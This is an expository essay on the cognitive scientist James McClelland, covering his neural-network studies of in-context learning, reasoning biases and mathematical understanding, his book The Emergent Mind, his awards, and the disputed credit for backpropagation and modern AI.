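In *Placing language in an integrated understanding system* (2020), McClelland, Felix Hill of DeepMind and three others argue that language is one part of a larger system for understanding situations. "The cat is on the mat" describes a relationship between objects, and a listener combines the sentence with sight, sound and memory to work out what is happening. In 2018, Milena Rabovsky, Steven Hansen and McClelland had built a network based on a similar idea. After each word, it updated its representation of the event the sentence described. The size of the update matched many findings about the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word is unexpected in its context.

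In the 2020 paper, McClelland and his coauthors wrote that language models use the same general principles as the brain, including learned connections and distributed representations. They attributed much of the models' recent progress to attention, a mechanism that sets how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. But most models of the time worked only with text and could not retain anything beyond a fixed stretch of it. The paper proposed adding other senses and a fast learning system like the hippocampus. Developers have since done some of this. Current models accept images and can search stored notes, though storing and searching notes usually doesn't change their connection weights.

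Language models have one fast way to learn, called in-context learning. Given a few examples of a new task in a prompt, they can often do the task without any change to their weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind, with McClelland as a coauthor, studied where this ability comes from. The transformer is the attention-based design behind today's language models.

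McClelland and his colleagues trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labeled characters, then a ninth for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times among the eight. A second class also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were drawn at random. The test used two classes of character that the network had never seen, with four labeled examples of each, so guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

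Networks that trained only on random draws memorized the labels of the training characters but did not learn to use the examples in their input. Bursty training produced in-context learning, and raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 strengthened it. Networks that learned better from context usually remembered fixed labels less well. The same network could do both when some classes were much more common than others, as words are, with the second most common class appearing half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not learn from context even with the same data.

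In this experiment in-context learning came from the statistics of experience, as McClelland has long argued that human abilities do. But the recurrent networks failed to learn it, which shows that the ability also depends on the architecture. The experiment used handwritten characters, so its results may not hold for large language models. In 2023 Aaditya Singh, Chan and others found that in-context learning in transformers can fade if training continues.

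The other experiment compared language models with people. People reason badly when logic and belief conflict. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments that had believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether language models have the same bias. They used Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5.

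The three tasks were judging whether arguments like those in the 1983 study were valid, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the Wason selection task. In the Wason task, people see four cards and pick the ones they must turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q." The right choices are the cards showing P and not-Q. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that none of 40 students solved an abstract version, but 29 solved one about checking whether beer drinkers were of legal age. The language-model study used realistic rules, such as one requiring skydivers to have parachutes, as well as arbitrary and nonsensical ones.

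Like people, the models answered more accurately when the content supported the correct inference. The models' confidence in an answer was related to how long people took to respond. But people did much worse than the large models on the Wason task and made different kinds of errors.

These models date from 2022 and 2023. Newer ones write out long chains of reasoning before answering and solve far harder logical problems, so they presumably make many fewer mistakes on puzzles like these. The 2024 results can't show whether belief still biases the mistakes they do make.

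McClelland told Stanford HAI that this research helps him persuade others that human thought is less strictly logical and more intuitive. Experiments had already shown the bias in people, and the models show that a network can acquire it from text without anyone building it in. This makes his explanation of the human bias more plausible but doesn't rule out others.

### Mathematical thinking

Mathematics is a hard case for McClelland because it looks like the purest example of manipulating symbols by rules. He answers that people can also grasp intuitively what a formula describes. They can learn $a + b = b + a$ as an explicit rule, but they can also see that two piles of stones make the same total whichever comes first. He accepts that rules are needed to prove that an insight is valid, but he thinks the insight itself often comes from intuitive knowledge.

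This research program starts with simple abilities. In a 2020 study, Alberto Testolin, Will Zou and McClelland found that deep networks showed some sensitivity to the number of items in an image before any training, and that experience made it more precise. This weakens the case that evolution must have supplied a dedicated number system. In two other projects, networks learned to count by imitating a skilled counter, and generally learned a new number task faster the more such tasks they had already learned. In *Are people still smarter than machines?* (2021), McClelland acknowledges that this work doesn't yet fully explain how children learn to count.

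He turned to trigonometry for more advanced mathematics. On the unit circle, which has radius 1, the cosine of an angle is the horizontal position of a point that has turned through that angle. At 60° this position is 0.5. Turning 60° the other way puts the point below the axis, but still at 0.5 horizontally, so $\cos(-\theta) = \cos(\theta)$. The same picture shows that adding half a turn moves the point to the opposite side, at −0.5, so $\cos(\theta + 180°) = -\cos(\theta)$. A student who has only memorized the first formula can't derive the second from it.

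In *Grounding mathematics in an integrated conceptual structure* (2025), Mickey and McClelland first gave trigonometry problems to 50 undergraduates who had studied the subject. Those who reported using the unit circle solved more of them, though this could mean that better students use the circle. So Mickey and McClelland gave other students a refresher lesson, which taught 35 of them formal rules and another 35 rules grounded in the circle. Both groups improved on the kinds of problems they had studied, but only the circle group improved on problems the lesson had not covered. A third study, with 64 participants, found that the circle gave students a procedure that worked without the rules and also helped them see what the rules meant.

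This is good evidence about teaching but weaker evidence against symbolic theories of the mind. The circle gave students information that the formal lesson did not, so a symbolic theorist can say that the students used that information to follow a better procedure.

McClelland's view of mathematics also gives him a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that human thought is inherently systematic. In the 2021 paper he says that people learn to think systematically, and that only those with advanced education or similar experience can do so in an abstract and general way. Andrew Nam and McClelland tested a related idea in 2024 by teaching adults a Sudoku strategy. Fewer than half learned a valid strategy, and those who had completed high school algebra and geometry were more likely to succeed. But people who do well in school may be better at such puzzles anyway. The result also doesn't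 answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's original example, because anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John" without studying geometry. The study is a problem for McClelland's own models too, because most people who mastered the task did so within 10 practice trials, far fewer than his networks usually need.

On his home page in 2019, McClelland described a long-term plan to build a simulated agent that could learn enough about numbers, algebra and geometry to pass the New York Regents exam in geometry, a statewide high school test. Stanford's list of his publications from 2021 to 2025 includes no paper about a network taking the exam.

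AI has since gone far beyond high school geometry. In January 2024 DeepMind reported that its AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 AI was also proving research results that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

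McClelland wanted an agent that would learn the principles as a way of understanding how people do, so the plan isn't obsolete just because AI can now pass the exam. AlphaGeometry learned very differently from a student taking a year of geometry. It trained on 100 million computer-generated examples and relied on a separate program that made deductions by explicit rules. A better test of his theory would limit a network to roughly the experience a student gets and check whether it makes the same mistakes while learning. It could also test whether lessons about the unit circle help the network with new problems as much as they helped the students.

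### *The Emergent Mind*

McClelland explained his current views for general readers in *The Emergent Mind* (2025), written with Gaurav Suri, a psychologist at San Francisco State University who had studied with him at Stanford. Its main claim is that thoughts are patterns of activity across many neurons, none of which is intelligent by itself. McClelland extends this to conscious experience. In KQED's *How Intelligence*, he describes it as arising from integrated activity across several brain areas, with no "little man in the head" watching. Language models resemble minds in that their knowledge also lies in connection weights, even when their output appears to follow rules. Kirkus Reviews praised the book as "rich but accessible" in a short review, but didn't examine the evidence for its claims.

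Despite the resemblance, he says in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New book sheds light on intelligence in humans and machines* that people are "still smarter than our machines in many ways." The difference he stresses most is that language models need about 100,000 times as much language as a person. In the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute interview, he compares a 20-year-old with a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the base for its early 2025 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Dividing by 100,000 gives 148 million, or about 20,000 a day for 20 years, a reasonable estimate of what a person hears and reads. In the same interview he also speaks of 100,000 lifetimes, which would make the gap about four times larger.

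The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models learn dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows. Since 2023, researchers in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge have trained models on 100 million words or fewer, and some of these models do well on tests of English grammar. But no one has built a model that matches a 20-year-old's general abilities after training on only as much language as a person experiences by that age.

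McClelland partly blames backpropagation. Suppose a model reads "John likes coffee with cream and honey" after predicting "sugar" as the last word. The useful lesson is that John has unusual taste, but backpropagation makes small changes to a huge number of connections, and the model may become less likely to predict "sugar" for everyone. It then needs many more sentences about ordinary coffee drinkers to correct the error. He wants to learn from neuroscience how the brain selects the right connections to change.

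He also thinks AI lacks the two-way interaction that he and Rumelhart built into their 1981 model, where words affected the perception of letters as well as the reverse. In the brain, he argues, the parts of a thought support one another, which is why people can keep a sentence in mind if it makes sense but not if it is in a language they don't know. He cites patients who have lost the meanings of words and can no longer keep a sequence of words in mind.

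This criticism is partly right. Within a single pass through a standard transformer, later layers don't send signals back to earlier ones. But McClelland goes too far when he says that one part of an image can't affect how a model interprets another, because attention in image transformers makes this possible. A language model's output also becomes part of its input as it generates text, so earlier conclusions can shape later processing. McClelland also notes that neuroscientists still disagree about what the brain's backward connections do.

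The cognitive scientists Guest and Martin (2025) raise a more general challenge in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*. They divide connectionism into an older kind, before about 2010, and a newer kind. For the older kind, they quote McClelland, who wrote in 2009 that models are tools for "exploring the implications of ideas" and that a good fit to data never proves a model is the true explanation. They argue that newer connectionists tend to treat accurate prediction as if it were understanding. They also object to industry funding of the science and to companies keeping many models' code and training data secret.

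McClelland's experiment with DeepMind on handwritten characters follows the older connectionist approach, because the researchers controlled all the networks' input and changed one property at a time. Their study of reasoning is more open to criticism, because its models came from companies that had not published their full training data. Outsiders therefore can't check how many discussions of the Wason task the data included. A model might show a human bias because it learned as people do, or because its training data included a great deal of text by people who have the bias.

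In *Where Intelligence Really Comes From*, Suri and McClelland say that current AI systems, unlike people, mostly react to inputs and don't pursue goals of their own. They add that the real intelligence still belongs to the engineers. That claim is hard to maintain now that AI finds proofs that mathematicians could not. Suri and McClelland expect AI to develop goals, which would make it more flexible but also more dangerous, and they call for safeguards like those that encourage people to behave well toward one another. They don't say whether governments or companies should set these safeguards.

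## Honors, and how much credit he is due for modern AI

McClelland and Rumelhart shared four major awards for the PDP work between 1993 and 2002. McClelland won most of his later prizes alone, partly because Rumelhart had to retire from Stanford in 1998 with Pick's disease, a degenerative brain disorder similar to Alzheimer's. Rumelhart died in 2011.

| Year | Honor | Shared with | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
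| 1993 | Howard Crosby Warren Medal, Society of Experimental Psychologists | Rumelhart | PDP |
| 1996 | Distinguished Scientific Contribution Award, American Psychological Association | Rumelhart | PDP |
| 2001 | Membership of the National Academy of Sciences | – | Research as a whole |
| 2002 | Grawemeyer Award in Psychology | Rumelhart | PDP, as an idea |
| 2002 | IEEE Neural Networks Pioneer Award | Rumelhart | PDP |
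| 2003–04 | William James Fellow Award, Association for Psychological Science | – | Connectionist models in psychology |
| 2010 | David E. Rumelhart Prize | – | An alternative to the symbolic theory |
| 2014 | National Academy of Sciences Prize in Psychological and Cognitive Sciences | Elizabeth Spelke | Models of how activation spreads through brain networks |
| 2014 | Heineken Prize for Cognitive Science | – | Neural networks as models of cognition |
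| 2017 | Corresponding Fellowship of the British Academy | – | Research as a whole |
| 2024 | Golden Goose Award | Rumelhart, Hinton | PDP and its later effect on AI |

Two of the honors McClelland received individually had gone to Rumelhart about ten years earlier. Rumelhart entered the National Academy in 1991, and the Association for Psychological Science gives his award citation on its *1992 William James Fellow Award* page.

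McClelland won the 2002 Grawemeyer Award, though he dates it to 2001 on his home page. The confusion arises because Stanford News Service announced the award in 2001, in *Psychology Professor David Rumelhart wins Grawemeyer Award*. The University of Louisville gives the $200,000 prize for an idea rather than lifetime achievement, and a committee of laypeople takes part in the selection.

Most of these prizes reward work on the human mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *2003-2004 William James Fellow Award* citation credits McClelland with showing that many simple units can together produce behavior that looks rule-governed. AI comes up in passing, if at all. *McClelland and Colleague Win $200,000 Psychology Prize* (Carnegie Mellon News, 2002) lists it last among the fields that PDP had affected.

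The Heineken Prizes organization goes further, claiming that the 1986 books ended the era in which scientists modeled the brain as a simple computer. This is too strong, since Pinker was still defending rules in 2002. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences presented McClelland with the Heineken Prize, worth $200,000, in Amsterdam in October 2014.

Earlier that year McClelland and the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke had become the first winners of the National Academy's prize in psychological and cognitive sciences. According to Social Science Space's *McClelland, Spelke Win Inaugural NAS Mind Prize* (2014), Spelke won for her work on how infants, children and adults represent numbers, objects and people. The academy thus honored both sides of a debate, since Spelke has argued that much of this ability is present from the start of life, while McClelland has spent much of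 his career trying to show how such abilities could come from learning.

McClelland was president of the Cognitive Science Society in 1991–92 and of the Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (FABBS) in 2010–11, and he headed the psychology section of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2013–14. His vita also lists his election to the American Philosophical Society in 2008 and honorary doctorates from Sofia and Brussels.

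### The Rumelhart Prize

McClelland and Robert Glushko presented the plan for the Rumelhart Prize at the Cognitive Science Society's meeting in August 2000 (Bechtel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2010, *The Rumelhart Prize at 10*). Glushko was Rumelhart's doctoral student in the 1970s and later became a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. His foundation pays the $100,000 award each year. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering David E. Rumelhart (1942-2011)*, Glushko explains that winners must also be role models in how they do science, because Rumelhart was generous with his time and ideas.

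McClelland chaired the selection committee from 2000 to 2007. Hinton won the first prize, in 2001, and Jeffrey Elman, McClelland's collaborator on TRACE, won in 2007. UC San Diego quoted McClelland, as chair, calling Elman's contributions "truly groundbreaking." The committee chose some of McClelland's friends in those years, but it also chose people from other traditions, such as John Anderson, whose models of thinking use explicit rules.

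In 2010 McClelland became the tenth winner of the Rumelhart Prize, which he had helped to create. Robert Goldstone of Indiana University chaired the prize committee by then, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *The Rumelhart Prize Reaches a Decade* (2010), so McClelland didn't preside over his own selection. The citation on the society's *David E. Rumelhart Prize* page covers his work from the cascade model to semantic memory and doesn't mention AI.

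### The case for the PDP group

In September 2024, the three men's framework won the Golden Goose Award, which honors federally funded research that seemed odd or obscure at first but later brought large benefits. The benefit in this case was modern AI, and FABBS (2024) credits the framework with creating "a whole new economic sector."

The argument for giving McClelland credit for modern AI is mostly historical. The PDP group revived interest in neural networks and made backpropagation widely known. In 2012 Hinton and two students used backpropagation to train a large network to classify images. Hinton recalls that the network got about 15% wrong, compared with 25% for other systems. Companies then trained ever larger networks, and some of these became chatbots.

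There is good evidence that the books reached a wide audience. According to *Machine Learning in Psychometrics and Psychological Research*, Walter Schneider observed in 1987 that many courses on connectionism already used them. They have been cited over 30,000 times, according to the Golden Goose Award history. In 1988 McClelland and Rumelhart added a handbook with programs and exercises so students could run the models themselves.

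McClelland also has a link to language models that the award's history leaves out. In 1990 Elman described a network that read sentences one word at a time and learned by predicting the next word, which is how today's language models get most of their training. McClelland, Axel Cleeremans and David Servan-Schreiber had already published a study in 1989 of how networks of this design learn sequences generated by a simple grammar.

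But the Cognitive Science Society's *The Golden Goose Award to David Rumelhart, James McClelland, and Geoffrey Hinton* goes too far in calling language models an application of PDP. The mathematician Claude Shannon was studying text prediction by 1951, and Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer in 2017. The award's supporters also have a reason to credit a huge industry directly to early grants, because they want the government to keep funding basic research.

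### Who invented backpropagation

Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams wrote the 1986 *Nature* paper that made backpropagation famous, as well as the chapter on the method in the PDP books. McClelland did not co-write either. He was in Boston while Rumelhart was working on the method. In his 2011 memoir of Rumelhart, he recalls asking what his friend had been up to and getting answers like "oh nothing" or "working on a graphics program."

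Whether Rumelhart invented the method depends on what one means by it. Suppose a weight $w$ affects the activation $h$ of a unit in the middle of a network, which affects the output $y$, which determines the error $E$. By the chain rule of calculus,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

If a thousand weights lead into that unit, the first two factors are the same for all of them, so a program can calculate those factors once, starting at the output and working backward. The obvious alternative, changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network to see how the error changes, takes a thousand extra runs.

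Control theorists were using the backward calculation by the early 1960s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described an efficient general version in his master's thesis. The thesis included computer code but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the idea further in his 1974 dissertation and described a use for neural networks in 1981. David Parker rediscovered the method by 1985. Grossberg, in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, also credits the Japanese researcher Shun'ichi Amari.

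Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose own group has claims to early work in deep learning, has argued hardest for these predecessors. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he credits Linnainmaa with the algorithm and Werbos with its first specific application to neural networks. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complains that the 1986 paper didn't cite the inventors. He adds that by then a dollar bought about 10,000 times as much computing as in the 1960s, which made the paper's demonstrations much easier.

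The omission was probably due to ignorance. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the PDP group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and Werbos's work went largely unnoticed until Parker found it. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, separates priority from "paternity," which roughly means that later researchers built on the work. He credits Linnainmaa only with priority but Werbos with both. Werbos's claim to paternity is harder to accept if so few people knew of his work before Parker found it.

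Hinton agrees that others invented backpropagation first. Cai and Yuan (2020), in *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, report that he said so during a public dispute with Schmidhuber. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), he said in a 2018 interview that his contribution was to show that backpropagation could learn distributed representations. One network in the *Nature* paper learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Its input only named people, but some of its units came to represent a person's nationality or generation. Schmidhuber accepts that the paper showed that backpropagation could learn such useful representations, and that it helped make the method popular.

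McClelland told Stanford HAI that others developed backpropagation "at around the same time," but that Rumelhart and Hinton's demonstrations were what caught people's attention. "Around the same time" is fair to Parker but not to Linnainmaa, whose work came 16 years before the *Nature* paper.

### From 1986 to 2012

Modern AI took another 26 years to arrive, which suggests that backpropagation was not enough to produce it. As late as 2011, the best-known AI system was IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and was not a neural network.

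Part of the problem was that error signals shrank as they passed back through the layers. Many units of the time had an S-shaped response whose slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are close to 1, five such layers reduce the signal to at most $0.25^5$, or about a thousandth of its original size, so the earliest weights hardly change. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) describes how Hinton got around this in the early 2000s by training neighboring layers in pairs, using a simplified Boltzmann machine, and then adjusting the whole network with backpropagation.

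Within a few years, graphics processors were fast enough to make this step unnecessary. Researchers also had far more data, including ImageNet, the large collection of labeled images that Fei-Fei Li's team built and Hinton's group used in 2012. The Golden Goose history itself attributes the breakthroughs of the 2010s to massive increases in data and computing power.

McClelland had little to do with any of this. "I was never thinking about building an AI," he told Stanford HAI, and his early grants support this. The National Science Foundation gave him $96,000 in 1976 and $120,000 in 1980 for projects on reading. He did work on learning algorithms with Hinton, and in 1988 they published recirculation, a procedure that sends activity around a loop and compares it before and after, which avoids a separate backward pass for errors. They meant it to be more like the brain, but AI developers didn't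 adopt it as a replacement for backpropagation.

### The Nobel Prize

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks." Hopfield's 1982 network stores many memories in the same set of connections. Given part of a memory, it changes its units step by step to lower a quantity like physical energy, and usually settles on the whole memory. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added randomness and extra units to make the Boltzmann machine. Hinton had given up editing the PDP books to work on it.

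The Nobel committee put more weight on Hinton's Boltzmann machine, which has closer ties to physics, than on backpropagation and deep learning, which Grossberg describes as the basis for the prize. McClelland's absence is therefore weak evidence about his influence on AI. Rumelhart had died years earlier and was ineligible under the Nobel rules, so his absence isn't evidence about his influence. The PDP group also drew on the work of Hopfield, whose idea of an energy landscape Rumelhart adapted for the group's books.

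### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides mostly agree on the dates but disagree about whether credit should go to the people who published a method first or to those who got others to use it. Neither Rumelhart nor McClelland has a claim to backpropagation if credit goes to the first to publish. Assigning credit by influence instead requires asking how AI would have developed without the PDP group.

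Backpropagation would probably have reached neural network researchers anyway, since Werbos and Parker had both arrived at it by 1985. Hopfield's paper also helped revive interest in neural networks by drawing many physicists into the field in the 1980s. Hinton had been committed to networks since his doctoral work at Edinburgh, before he met McClelland. But he calls going to San Diego one of the best decisions he ever made, so the group there may have mattered a good deal to him.

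The books' popularity is also better evidence of influence on psychology than on AI. In the 2018 interview, Hinton said that psychologists saw an algorithm that could learn representations as a big breakthrough, while machine learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation when other methods worked better. McClelland therefore deserves a large share of the credit for bringing neural networks back into psychology, but only a small and indirect share for modern AI.

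That estimate could be too low if many of the people who built deep learning first learned about neural networks from the PDP books. Bernhard Mehlig, a physicist who wrote a 2021 textbook on neural networks, told Physics Today that he learned about them from "books from the 1980s," but didn't say which ones.
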